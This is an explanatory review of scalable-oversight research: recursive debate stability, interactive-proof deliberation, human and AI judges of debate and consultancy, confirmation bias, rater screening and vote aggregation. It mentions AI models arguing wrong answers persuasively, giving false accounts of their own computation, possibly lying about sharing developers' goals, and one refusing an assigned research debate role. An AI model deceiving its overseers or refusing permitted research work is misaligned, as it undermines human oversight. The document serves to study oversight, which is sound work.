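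Suppose a false claim has 100 parts, only one of which is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator can tell which. The estimator gives each part a 99% chance of being true. It can still give the whole claim almost no chance of being true, because it is confident that one part is false. Any part the prover chooses is almost certainly true, so the estimate is off by only one percentage point. The prover therefore gains very little, and the estimator wins without finding the false part.

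The drawback is that an estimator can use the same tactic against a true claim that depends on every part. The method therefore guarantees success for true claims only if the argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε whenever each part is wrong with probability at most ε. A lower ρ means a more stable argument.

| Argument | What would overturn it | ρ |
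|---|---|---|
| A drug works if most studies say so, and two thirds do. | A quarter of the supporting studies are wrong. | 4 |
| A drug works if most studies say so, and 50 of 99 do. | Any one of the 50 is wrong. | 50 |
| A claim holds if all of its ten parts do. | Any one of the ten is wrong. | 10 |

The list for the refusal claim is like the last row. With ten parts and a 5% error rate for each, the conclusion could be wrong up to 50% of the time, or 40% if the errors are independent. A researcher could make a claim more robust by testing it in many different ways and concluding only that it holds in most of them.

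Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win if it has a stable argument and can answer every part correctly. They also prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, even when the argument is unstable, without needing vastly more computing power. In the proof, the computing power the estimator needs grows exponentially with the number of parts at each split, so each split must have few parts. A true claim that has only unstable arguments will lose. The original definition of stability caused an error in the main theorem, which the July 2026 version corrects.

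Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, found a simpler procedure that covers the same problems. The second debater can either show that an argument is too sensitive, in which case the debater who made it loses, or choose a part at random for closer examination. If someone claims that two thirds of the papers in a field support a conclusion when most do not, at least a quarter of the papers they cite must fail to support it, so 11 random checks have about a 96% chance of exposing the lie. If they instead claim that 50 of 99 papers support it, only one of those 50 may be bad, and finding it could mean checking all 50.

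When the parts need splitting again, the chances multiply, so two levels with ρ = 4 leave a 1 in 16 chance per attempt. Li and colleagues prove that no procedure can do substantially better if it relies only on human judgements and uses no information about how people reach them. Their guarantee holds for every claim, not just on average like the earlier one.

Both papers are mathematical and include no experiments with people. They treat the human judge's answers as correct by definition, so a mistake that every judge makes would count as the truth. They address flaws that debaters can't find, but not what happens when raters misjudge the small parts they are given to check.

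### Deliberation as an interactive proof

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, do allow for human mistakes. In computer science, an interactive proof is a procedure in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier, who asks questions that a false claim would be likely to fail. In their version the prover is a language model and the verifier is a person. The guarantees require several conditions:

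- The claim is definitely true or false, and stays the same throughout.
- For each check, there is a known limit *q* on the chance that a false claim would pass if the person made no mistakes, whatever the model says.
- The person carries out each check correctly with at least a known probability *c*, even if the model tries to make it confusing.
- When the claim is true, the model gives an adequate answer with at least a known probability *a*.
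- The person has time for enough checks.

Allowing for human error, a false claim passes one check with a probability of at most

1 − *c*(1 − *q*)

The person rejects the claim if any check fails. They accept it once the product of these limits over all the passed checks is no higher than the risk they chose at the start. The chance of ever accepting a false claim is therefore no higher than that risk. The chance of accepting a true claim is at least the product of *a* × *c* over all the checks.

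Small checks are useful only if people hardly ever get them wrong. For example, suppose each check would catch a false claim half the time and the person is 90% reliable. The chance that a false claim passes one check is then at most 1 − 0.9 × 0.5, or 55%. Requiring six passes lowers that limit to 2.8%, below a target of 5%. But even if the model always answers well, the guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim is only 0.9⁶, or 53%. With 99% reliability, five checks are enough to meet the target, and the guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim rises to 95%.

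Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with the multiplication of two 20-by-20 tables of numbers. A known shortcut uses random numbers to test a proposed answer, and each test catches a wrong answer at least half the time. Five such tests together accept a wrong answer at most 3.3% of the time and a correct answer at least 91% of the time. Doing the full multiplication once, with the same total effort, could accept a wrong answer up to 6.2% of the time, which misses the 5% target. These figures depend on assumptions about how demanding each task is for a person. If the full multiplication were half as demanding as assumed, it would meet the target too.

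Random checking works badly in their other example. An organizer wants to know whether a conference schedule meets all of 100 requirements, and checks one at random each time with 90% reliability. Reaching the 5% target takes 332 passed checks, or 1,663 if only a fifth of the checks are random and the rest follow up on the conversation. Checking all 100 requirements once would be far quicker. Obfuscated arguments pose the same difficulty, since one unmet requirement makes the claim false and a random check will usually miss it.

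Claims about AI cognition often fail the conditions for using the method. Zhang and colleagues exclude claims about how a program behaves on every possible input, which rules out "this feature makes the model refuse medical questions" as a general claim. The method could apply to a narrower claim about a fixed set of recorded replies. Nobody can supply the limit *q* for a claim about intention, because there is no check that such a claim is known to fail when it is false.

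No one has tested the method with people. Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which one AI model questioned another. The simulations did not follow the method's prescribed checks or its rule for accepting a claim. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's right answers unchanged and 15% of its wrong ones. When the researchers told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer, Haiku accepted it 6% to 9% of the time. On harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 25% of the right answers and 32% of the wrong ones, so its approval on these questions was not evidence that an answer was right.

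Zhang and colleagues propose a study in which three groups would have equal time to check a claim. The first would check it all at once, the second would check it in parts with the evidence laid out, and the third would check it in parts and ask the model for evidence as they go. Comparing the first two groups would show whether splitting the claim helps, and comparing the last two would show whether questioning the model helps further.

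## Helping raters with AI arguments

When raters can't check a claim themselves, even one part at a time, AI systems can give them arguments about whether it is true. These arguments are easy to produce and read, but AI systems can argue as fluently for a false answer as for a true one. Researchers have therefore measured whether such arguments make people more accurate or only more confident.

### What the rater sees

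Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people about US policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The two possible answers were that the government banned the flights, which was true, and that it paid for research into them and then decided they weren't viable. A rater who doesn't know the answer could get help in several ways.

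| Procedure | What the rater sees | Accuracy of a rater who always agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Open chat | An assistant's replies to whatever the rater asks | The same as the assistant's |
| Consultancy | One AI system's case for an answer that the researchers assigned to it at random | 50% |
| Open consultancy | One AI system's case for the answer it gives when asked directly | The same as the system's |
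| Critique | An answer, with an AI system's list of possible flaws or points to check | Depends on how often the criticisms are right |
| Debate | Two AI systems' cases for opposite answers, with replies to each other | The rater can't agree with both |

Consultancy is an easy baseline to beat, because the system argues for the wrong answer half the time and a rater who always trusts it does no better than guessing. Researchers use it as a stand-in for ordinary training with human feedback, in which a rater sees a persuasive answer and nobody argues against it. Open consultancy is a harder baseline, because the system chooses which answer to argue for. If it chooses correctly 75% of the time, a rater who always agrees will score 75% without checking anything, so any other procedure has to beat 75% to be worth using.

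### Early experiments

In the first test of open chat, by Bowman and colleagues, participants with an assistant's help raised their accuracy from 57% to 75% on exam questions and from 49% to 77% on questions about a story they had no time to read in full. They did better than the assistant alone, whose best scores were 66% and 67%. Participants reported that it helped to ask for specific facts before asking the question itself. They also put each option to the assistant as a separate true-or-false question, clearing the conversation in between, to see whether it contradicted itself. For the story, they asked for quotations and looked them up.

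Debate was slower to show results. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018, on the theory that it is harder to defend a lie than to expose one. Carro and colleagues recount that the first trials, which used short debates about stories, did not make judges more accurate. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues got a better result with human debaters. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about that experiment, they hired half of New York University's debate team to argue about a story the judge could not see. Judges did significantly better with debate than with consultancy, and their confidence was a better guide to whether they were right.

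In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with AI models, and non-expert judges reached up to 88% accuracy. Under consultancy in the same experiments, judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and so became less accurate. Also in 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues used weaker AI models as judges on a wide range of tasks. Debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly, unless the debaters had information that the judge lacked.

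Judging a debate about a hidden story is easier in one respect than judging a technical claim. The judge can't see the story but would understand it, so a debater can win by quoting the right sentence. A rater judging a technical claim may see all the evidence and still not know what it means.

*NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes an attempt to study that second situation. Five people who couldn't program saw a short piece of code, an input and two possible outputs, and had to say which output was right. In each of two small pilots, they judged 8 of 10 debates correctly. They also judged 10 of 10 consultancies correctly in the first pilot and 9 of 10 in the second.

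These figures don't show that consultancy is better, because the researchers needed consultants who could mislead a non-programmer, and the models were bad at it. In one example, a program counted the sentences beginning with the word "I" in the input "Hello world". The consultant assigned to argue for the wrong answer, 1, could only appeal to the program's "metaphorical" analysis of sentences, which didn't fool the judge. When the researchers switched to Claude 3 Opus, it refused to argue if the instructions hinted at deception, and it sometimes changed sides on easy questions. On harder questions, the models arguing for the right answer also made many mistakes. The researchers abandoned the project in that form.

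Both wrong verdicts in the first pilot's debates concerned the same program. It returned 222 for the number 8 and base 3, because it repeatedly subtracted the base instead of dividing by it. The wrong answer was 22, which is 8 in base 3, and the names in the code would lead a reader to expect that conversion. Gemma made a similar mistake when the names "max" and "min" misled it about a function's range.

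### Answering what you know and copying the rest

Bowman and colleagues' participants may have succeeded without being especially good at judging the assistant's claims. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the conversations and found that participants were less likely to answer exam questions correctly when they had talked to the assistant for longer. They sent it an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered the questions they knew and deferred to the assistant on the others.

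The pattern could also arise because people talk for longer about questions they find hard. But the simple strategy could have been enough to produce the participants' scores. With four options, someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses the rest will score 57% (0.43 + 0.57 × 0.25), as the participants did on their own. The assistant also scored 57% when asked directly. Someone who answers the 43% they know and copies the assistant on the rest will score about 75% (0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57), as the participants did with the assistant's help.

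The close match is partly luck. The calculation assumes that the assistant was just as accurate on the questions people didn't know, which probably overestimates its accuracy on them. For the story, the same calculation gives 72%, but participants scored 77%, and Recchia and colleagues found no link there between conversation length and accuracy. Those participants could check the assistant's quotations against the text, which may explain the difference.

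When two team members make different mistakes, the team can outperform both of them, an effect researchers call complementarity. However, Recchia and colleagues cite a 2024 review by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI systems, and on average the teams did worse than the better member did alone. Teams tended to gain when the person was the better of the two, and to lose when the AI system was.

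Answering the questions you know and copying the assistant on the rest stops working as oversight as models improve. Its advantage over copying everything is the share of questions the person knows multiplied by the share the assistant gets wrong. For the exam questions, that is 0.43 × 0.43, or about 18 percentage points. With an assistant that is right 95% of the time, it falls to 0.43 × 0.05, or about 2 points. Once the assistant knows everything the person knows, the advantage is zero, because every remaining mistake is on a question where the person defers. The team would then score higher than before, but the person would catch none of the assistant's errors. Lay raters are already close to that position with claims about a model's internal computation, because they know almost nothing about it.

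### When people can't rely on what they know

The questions in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment covered medicine, two areas of law and Lojban, an invented language, and participants were unlikely to be able to answer them alone. Each of 192 people recruited online answered four two-option questions, first alone and then after talking to GPT-3.5. The model's initial answer, recorded beforehand, was right on three of the four. The researchers told participants that the assistant was usually but not always right, and taught them the questioning techniques that Bowman and colleagues' participants had recommended.

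The conversations raised accuracy from 55% to 71%, but participants would have scored 75% by copying the model's initial answers. Half of the participants had also read the model's arguments for both options before the conversation, in a kind of one-round debate. Those who had read the arguments scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. They did better than the others on the questions the model had got wrong, though the researchers had not planned this comparison.

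Participants answered correctly on 72 of the 192 occasions when the model's initial answer was wrong. In 20 of those conversations, the model later gave the right answer. In 40, participants caught it contradicting itself, worked out the answer from several replies, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions won't work against a model that is consistently wrong or that deceives competently.

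### When research increases confidence in a wrong answer

In the second experiment, participants could check the model's answers online. The researchers paid 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 questions each on the same four subjects over several weeks. For each question, participants used a slider to estimate how likely each option was to be correct. They estimated again after reading GPT-4's answer and its reasons, and a final time after about 20 minutes of online research. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, but participants knew only that it was right "most of the time, but not all of the time".

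Half of the participants also received a form of critique, a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. The list didn't improve their accuracy, which was 73%, compared with 74% for those without it. Experts judged that only about 40% of the questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

On average, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing their own research, even when the answer was wrong. Confidence also rose in a later group who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer, so carelessness is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increase to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favor evidence that supports what a person already believes. They suggest participants grew more confident in the whole answer whenever they found support for any part of it.

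One of the Lojban questions shows how this could happen. Participants had to choose the better translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The two options differed in only one word, which GPT-4 translated as "cry" in one and "scream" in the other. GPT-4's list of checks included looking up both words, which could settle the question. It also included checking the translation of "At the funeral, I", which was the same in both options. Someone who confirmed that translation would have found GPT-4 reliable on one point but learned nothing about which option was right.

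Confirmation bias may not be the only explanation. Some participants may have found web pages that really did support the wrong answer, and participants moved less towards GPT-4's wrong answers than towards its right ones. Ten other people researched the questions without any AI help. Their average score was 73%, about the same as everyone else's, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show that seeing GPT-4's answers held the best participants back, but the possibility deserves a larger test.

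Recchia, Mangat and colleagues say in the published version, *Confirmation Bias* (2026), that their results apply only to the simple procedures they tested and reveal little about scalable oversight in general. But they want future studies to test whether a procedure beats deferring to the model. In 2025 they knew of no published experiment in which human judges did better with any oversight procedure than with open consultancy from a leading model.

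Raters may also lean towards a model's answer before they see it. Recchia and colleagues give the example of a rater who must decide whether a powerful model is telling the truth when it claims to share its developers' goals. The rater can guess what the model will say and may know that it is usually right about other things. An employer who hopes for a favorable verdict would add pressure to accept the claim.

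### Judges with strong beliefs

Debate at least ensures that a rater hears the other side. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested whether this helps people who already hold strong views. They recruited 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 who were skeptical of the scientific consensus. Participants judged specific claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical masks, before and after discussing them with GPT-4o over three rounds of debate or consultancy. Each procedure had 448 sessions.

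| Judges | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64% → 71% | 63% → 56% |
| Skeptical | 62% → 69% | 59% → 64% |
| All | 63% → 70% | 61% → 60% |

Debate helped both groups by about 7 points. For skeptical judges, debate's final advantage over consultancy was 5 points, which could easily be due to chance.

Consultants were persuasive whether or not they were right. When a consultant argued against a judge's first answer, 75% of the judges who had been wrong switched to the right answer, but 51% of those who had been right switched to the wrong one. Mainstream judges abandoned a correct answer less often in debates (9%) than in consultancies (23%).

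Judges were still overconfident after a debate. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's stated confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better, and a judge who always says 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, so after consultancies they scored worse than if they had always said 50%.

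The debaters in this experiment could cite scientific sources, which gave them information that most judges lacked. The results therefore fit the earlier pattern, in which debate worked best when debaters could bring new evidence. It is less clear how well debate works when debaters have only what they learned in training.

### Debate on unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues gave their debaters no documents. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements on ten scientific and technical topics, including nuclear fusion, quantum computers and lab-grown embryo models. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, each with three turns of up to 100 words. The analysis covered answers from 507 people across five experiments, though the main debate result comes from only 92 of them.

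Before each debate, participants answered a general question on the topic, such as whether anyone had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. The researchers used these answers to select a sample in which about half the people started with the right general belief and half with the wrong one. This let them see whether debate corrected people who had been wrong and whether it misled those who had been right. Because the researchers selected for this balance, the starting accuracy is not an estimate of what the public knows.

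| Group | People | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, right general belief | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Debate, wrong general belief | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Debate, everyone | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy, everyone | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

After the debate, 19 people switched from the wrong statement to the right one and only 4 switched the other way, which is good evidence that the debates made people more accurate. Consultancy did not make people more accurate, but it raised their average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale. Confidence rose less after debate, from 58 to 68.

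The final accuracy of 57.6% is still modest. Guessing would give 50%, and with 92 judges the margin of error is about 10 points, so this score alone doesn't show that judges did better than guessing. Judges who started with the wrong general belief stayed below 50% after the debate. Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. They got 58% right, which is also too close to chance to show that the benefit carried over.

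A larger sample gives a more precise but smaller estimate. In two of the other experiments, people also read a debate and answered the same question again before a group discussion. Together with the 92, that makes 324 people, whose accuracy rose from 48% to 59%. The margin of error is about 5 points, so they did better than chance after reading the debate. But they still chose the wrong one of two statements about two times in five. The researchers also wrote the statements without having specialists verify them, so a few of the "right" answers might be wrong.

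Combining judges' answers produced the best scores. Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate and counted their answers as votes. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the person's confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. With this weighting, one person who is 90% confident outvotes two who are 30% and 40% confident.

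The researchers formed the groups after collecting the answers, so no group actually voted. After the debate, weighting the votes produced 47 correct groups instead of 45, a difference too small to mean much. Voting also didn't reliably correct groups in which most members had started with the wrong general belief. Even with weighted votes, only 44.4% of those groups were right after the debate.

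Discussion was not a good substitute for voting. In one experiment, small groups talked for up to ten minutes after reading a debate. Their accuracy went from 63% to 62%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Confidence still helped somewhat in deciding which answers to trust. Only about 28% of judges were at least 85% confident after a debate, but 75% of those judges were right.

### AI models as judges

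A company might prefer to have AI models judge the debates because models are cheaper and faster than people. Carro and colleagues found that debate made some AI judges less accurate. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance, while GPT-5.2's rose from 85% to 90%. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72% to 48%. The stronger models could already recall many of the facts, so a debate gave them little new information and plausible reasons to change a correct answer. Voting did not significantly improve the accuracy of AI panels, and increasing their size from three judges to seven made no clear difference.

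Rahman and colleagues had more success. After debates, GPT-4o scored 78.5% when they told it to judge as a person with a particular background and set of beliefs, and 69.8% without those instructions. The human judges scored 70.1%. The debaters in their study had sources to cite, which may explain part of the difference from Carro and colleagues' results.

In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (updated in June 2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found that debate on code, logic and math improved on consultancy only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. In an earlier round of tests, Elasky and Nakasako let the debaters choose their own answers, so both could be wrong. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. When both debaters were wrong, judges tended to endorse whichever argument sounded plausible, and reading the debate strengthened that tendency.

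These results can't replace tests with people. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, debate made human judges more accurate but made several AI judges less accurate on the same questions.

### Debates about what happens inside a model

None of these experiments asked judges about a model's internal workings, and Carro and colleagues mention no such test in their review of earlier research on debate. Their results on supersonic aircraft and Rahman and colleagues' results on masks may not carry over to a claim such as "the model got 95 by carrying the 1".

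The debaters may not know the answer. In the experiments with hidden stories, they could read the text, but a language model has no comparable access to its own computation, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's false account of its addition showed. Two copies of a model arguing about how it added 36 and 59 might just repeat what people usually say about addition. To argue usefully, they would need experimental results, such as what happened when researchers suppressed a feature. Software could confirm that the cited results are real, but the judge would still have to decide what they imply.

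Both debaters could also be wrong. Researchers usually write two statements, one of which is true. But if one debater says the model carried the 1 and the other says it remembered the answer, neither describes the two parallel paths that Lindsey and colleagues found. Judges would need the option to answer "neither" or "the evidence doesn't settle it", and the test would need to include cases where those answers are right. Even when one side is right, a long technical dispute could contain an obfuscated argument, with a flaw that neither debater can find.

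Raters' intuitions are another difficulty, because people expect a model to work the way people do. Levy and colleagues' participants did worse than chance at finding the sentences that influenced Qwen3's reasoning, which suggests they shared a wrong idea of how a model's reasoning text works. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, people who began with a wrong general belief were still wrong more often than not after the debate.

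Researchers could run a first test on claims with measured answers, such as those that Karvonen and colleagues collected. Half of the claims should be false. For example, two AI systems could argue about whether Qwen would still choose *Phineas and Ferb* if the show came last on the list. Researchers already know that it usually wouldn't. One group of people could see only the conversation, a second could also read one system's case for the answer it gives when asked directly, and a third could read a debate. Researchers would need about 360 people in each group, each judging one claim, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 60% to 70%.

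This design would not work for a claim such as "the model knew it was concealing its mistake", because without an answer key, the verdicts would show only which side was more persuasive.

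## Screening raters and combining their answers

A project that has measured answers for some of its claims can use those claims to test its raters before relying on them for the rest. It also needs to know what kinds of mistakes the raters make, because a majority vote can correct some mistakes and entrench others.

### Running a pilot

A pilot study uses gold items, which are questions with known answers mixed in with ordinary ones.

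1. Collect gold items of the same kind as the real claims. People who are good at spotting lizards in pictures may be hopeless at telling whether a hint changed a model's answer.
2. Use about as many false claims as true ones, and don't tell raters the proportion.
3. Give another group the same questions without the evidence. Their score is the real chance level.
4. Add a few attention checks, such as an instruction to choose the option furthest to the left.
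5. Record mistakes on true claims and false claims separately.
6. Collect enough answers to tell the raters from people who are guessing.

The control group in step 3 matters because the wording of a question can give away the answer, for example if the false claims are all oddly specific. Colin and colleagues' uninformative pictures served the same purpose. If the control group scores 58% and raters who see the evidence score 60%, the evidence helped very little.

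Attention checks catch raters who aren't reading, but not those who read carefully and still misunderstand. The second group is the bigger worry with claims about AI cognition.

Suppose raters accept 90% of true claims but also 60% of false ones. In a pilot with equal numbers of true and false claims, they are right 65% of the time. In a real batch where 80% of the claims are true, they are right 80% of the time, the same as someone who accepts every claim. Accuracy has to be measured separately for true and false claims to show that these raters catch only 40% of the false ones.

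The number of answers needed depends on how far above chance the raters are likely to be. Let *p*₀ be the chance level and *p*₁ the accuracy the researcher hopes to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting it, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the number of answers is

*n* = (1.96 √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)))² / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

With a chance level of 50% and a hoped-for accuracy of 60%, the pilot needs (0.98 + 0.41)² / 0.01, or about 194 answers, if every answer is independent. But answers from one person tend to resemble each other. If each rater judges 20 items and the correlation between one person's answers is 0.05, the total grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.05, or 1.95, to about 380 answers from 19 raters. The raters should judge different sets of items, since 380 answers about the same 20 claims would mostly measure how hard those claims are. Measuring how well raters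 catch false claims takes this many answers on false claims alone.

Twenty gold items are enough to estimate a group's average accuracy but too few to estimate one rater's. A pass mark of 15 out of 20 yes-or-no items would let through only 2% of guessers, but it would also reject 58% of raters who are right 70% of the time, and such raters are still useful. Those who pass will have been lucky on average, so their accuracy has to be measured again on new items.

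### Where gold items come from

For claims about AI cognition, a gold item needs an answer established by experiment. Researchers can get one by editing a prompt and measuring the effect, planting a hint, or replacing a feature label with a wrong one. For claims that a piece of reasoning is sound, they can use solutions that experts have checked.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) presents five collections of this kind, covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban. Each pairs questions with long solutions that experts have either approved or marked with specific errors. The longer version, *FindTheFlaws* (2025), describes the work involved in preparing the science questions. An AI model drafted solutions that argued for a wrong answer, and experts, most of them with PhDs, then revised 165 of the 198 drafts. They were instructed to make the errors subtle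 enough to fool a non-expert who had time to search the internet.

Even expert answer keys can be doubtful. For the medical collection, two clinicians answered each of 319 exam questions, spending a median of 29 minutes per question. On 97 questions, neither clinician chose the official answer. The question might have been very hard, the key might have been wrong, or British practice might differ from American. The researchers flagged all 97 as unreliable and left them out of their results. A pilot that had kept them would have counted some good answers as mistakes.

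Gold items that nobody could dispute are reasonable for checking that raters have understood the instructions, but accuracy on them will overstate accuracy on real items. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a study of annotation with AI help, took four test questions from examples on which earlier annotators had agreed very highly. Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) point out in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* that almost anyone can tell that the earth is not a cube, while few people know whether the Pacific is 34,000 or 36,000 feet deep. In their data, a crowd of 26 laypeople classified news articles correctly 82.6% of the time when professional fact-checkers had been unanimous and 74.2% when they had not.

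A rater can also reject a flawed argument for the wrong reason. In one of Recchia and colleagues' tests, programmers judged whether an argument about a piece of code was right. Their F1 score was 0.89, but when an argument was flawed, their account of the error matched the reference account only 60% of the time. For arguments that reached the right conclusion by faulty reasoning, the match rate was 26%. Some of these mismatches may come from two people describing the same bug differently. Still, a pilot should ask raters to point to the flaw on at least some items, because someone who rejects arguments on a vague suspicion may do worse on other kinds of error. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that planted errors can differ from those a deceptive model would make.

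### When a majority vote helps

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet studied majority votes on questions with two possible answers. He proved that if voters' mistakes are independent, adding voters makes the majority more reliable when each voter is right more than half the time, and less reliable when each is right less than half the time.

With five raters who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right when three, four or all five of them are:

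10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.17 = 0.84

| Accuracy of each rater | Majority of 5 | Majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 84% | 98% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 32% | 15% |

The bottom row applies more often than it might seem, because the theorem works on each type of claim separately. With the raters who accept 90% of true claims and catch 40% of false ones, a majority of five will accept 99% of the true claims but catch only 32% of the false ones. Voting makes these raters worse at catching false claims, which is probably what they were hired to do, but the loss doesn't show up in overall accuracy, which stays at about 65% on a balanced set.

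Raters whose errors are independent are harder to find than accurate raters. Suppose raters are right 80% of the time on most claims, but on a fifth of them they share a misconception and are right only 30% of the time. These might be false accounts a model gives of its reasoning that sound just like what a person would do. Each rater is right 70% of the time overall. A majority of five is right on 94% of the ordinary claims but only 16% of the misleading ones, or 79% overall. With 25 raters the total is 80%, and adding more doesn't help.

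Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, explain why this is normal. Condorcet's assumption requires that the truth be the last thing that influenced all the votes. But jurors all hear the same evidence, and it can mislead all of them. Raters who read the same transcript are in the same position, however many there are. Showing some of them different evidence, such as the result of an experiment, would help more than adding raters. Popular answers were also wrong more often than right in Levy and colleagues' test of reasoning texts.

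A pilot can detect shared mistakes by counting the gold items that every rater gets wrong. Five independent raters with 70% accuracy would all be wrong on about 0.2% of items, compared with 3.4% in the example with the shared misconception. Over 200 gold items, raters with the shared misconception would make about seven unanimous mistakes, while independent raters would probably make none.

### Estimating raters' errors without an answer key

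A simple majority vote gives careful and careless raters equal weight. Carro and colleagues weighted votes by confidence, which made little difference. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that weights raters by their accuracy and estimates that accuracy from the answers alone.

Suppose three raters judge 100 claims, half of them true. For simplicity, assume each rater is equally accurate on true and false claims.

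| Who disagrees | Claims |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 45 |
| Only Ana | 13 |
| Only Ben | 21 |
| Only Cam | 21 |

The method then goes through these steps:

1. **Treat the majority answer as right.** Ana agrees with it on 87 claims, and Ben and Cam on 79 each, so their first estimated accuracies are 87%, 79% and 79%.
2. **Work out how likely each answer is to be right.** The odds that Ana is right are 0.87/0.13, or 6.7 to 1. For Ben and for Cam they are 3.8 to 1. Where Ana disagrees with the other two, the odds favor them by 3.8 × 3.8 / 6.7, or 2.1 to 1. Ana therefore has a 32% chance of being right.
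3. **Score the raters again using these chances.** For each of those 13 claims, Ana gets 0.32 of a point, and Ben and Cam get 0.68 each. After the same calculation for the other claims, Ana's accuracy comes to 85%, and Ben's and Cam's to 74%.
4. **Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.**

| | First estimate | After one repeat | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's accuracy | 87% | 85% | 90% |
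| Ben's and Cam's accuracy | 79% | 74% | 70% |
| Chance that Ana is right when she disagrees with both | 32% | 41% | 62% |

By the end, the method has overruled the majority on 13 claims. It can do this because Ben and Cam each agree with Ana on 66 claims but with each other on only 58. If the raters' mistakes are independent, one good rater and two mediocre ones would produce this pattern. Accuracy rises from 87% under a simple majority to 90%. That is no better than following Ana on every claim, but nobody knew beforehand that she was the most accurate rater.

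The full method needs more answers because it estimates two error rates for each rater, one for true claims and one for false ones, along with the share of claims that are true. The Bayesian calculation for rare concepts, such as lizards, uses the same reasoning but starts from previously measured error rates.

Now suppose Ana is right about all 100 claims, while Ben and Cam share a misconception that makes them both wrong on the same 30. All three agree on 70 claims, and Ana disagrees with the other two on the remaining 30. Step 1 gives Ben and Cam scores of 100% and Ana 70%, and repeating the steps doesn't change them. The best rater has the worst score, and the method will discard her answers on the 30 claims that only she got right. Two perfect raters and one careless one could have given the same answers, so no calculation that uses only the answers can distinguish the two cases. A few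 gold items that test for the misconception could, because Ben and Cam would fail them and Ana wouldn't.

### Crowd fact-checking

Some of the best evidence for combining lay judgements comes from fact-checking. Allen and colleagues had 1,128 people on Mechanical Turk judge news articles that Facebook's software had flagged for checking. Each person saw the headline and opening lines of 20 articles from a set of 207, and some also saw where each article came from. Three professional fact-checkers researched every article in full. Among laypeople who saw the source, the average ratings of a politically balanced group of 22 had a correlation of 0.66 with the fact-checkers' average, slightly higher than the fact-checkers' correlation with one another (0.62).

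This comparison slightly overstates the crowd's performance, because an average of three fact-checkers is less erratic than any one of them. A fourth fact-checker who correlated at 0.62 with each of the others would correlate at about 0.72 with their average. So the crowd came close to matching a professional, which is still remarkable for people who had read only a few lines.

Crowds are better suited to fact-checking than to judging claims about AI cognition. People know something about politics, health and which newspapers to trust. Conservatives and liberals also tend to make different mistakes, which can partly cancel out in a balanced group. There is no obvious group whose misconceptions about language models are the opposite of everyone else's. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* found that on more specialized annotation tasks, crowdworkers' agreement with the original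 coders stayed low even when those coders agreed well among themselves.

Volunteers pose another problem because they can choose what to check. On the social network X, users of Community Notes write corrections to misleading posts, and other users rate them. A note becomes public only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. Wack, Warren and Alam (*The Laziness of the Crowd*, 2026) studied 2,250 posts about vaccines for which someone had proposed a note. They asked paid participants how hard each post would be to check. Notes became public for 9.3% of the posts that participants judged easiest to check and 5.0% of those they judged hardest.

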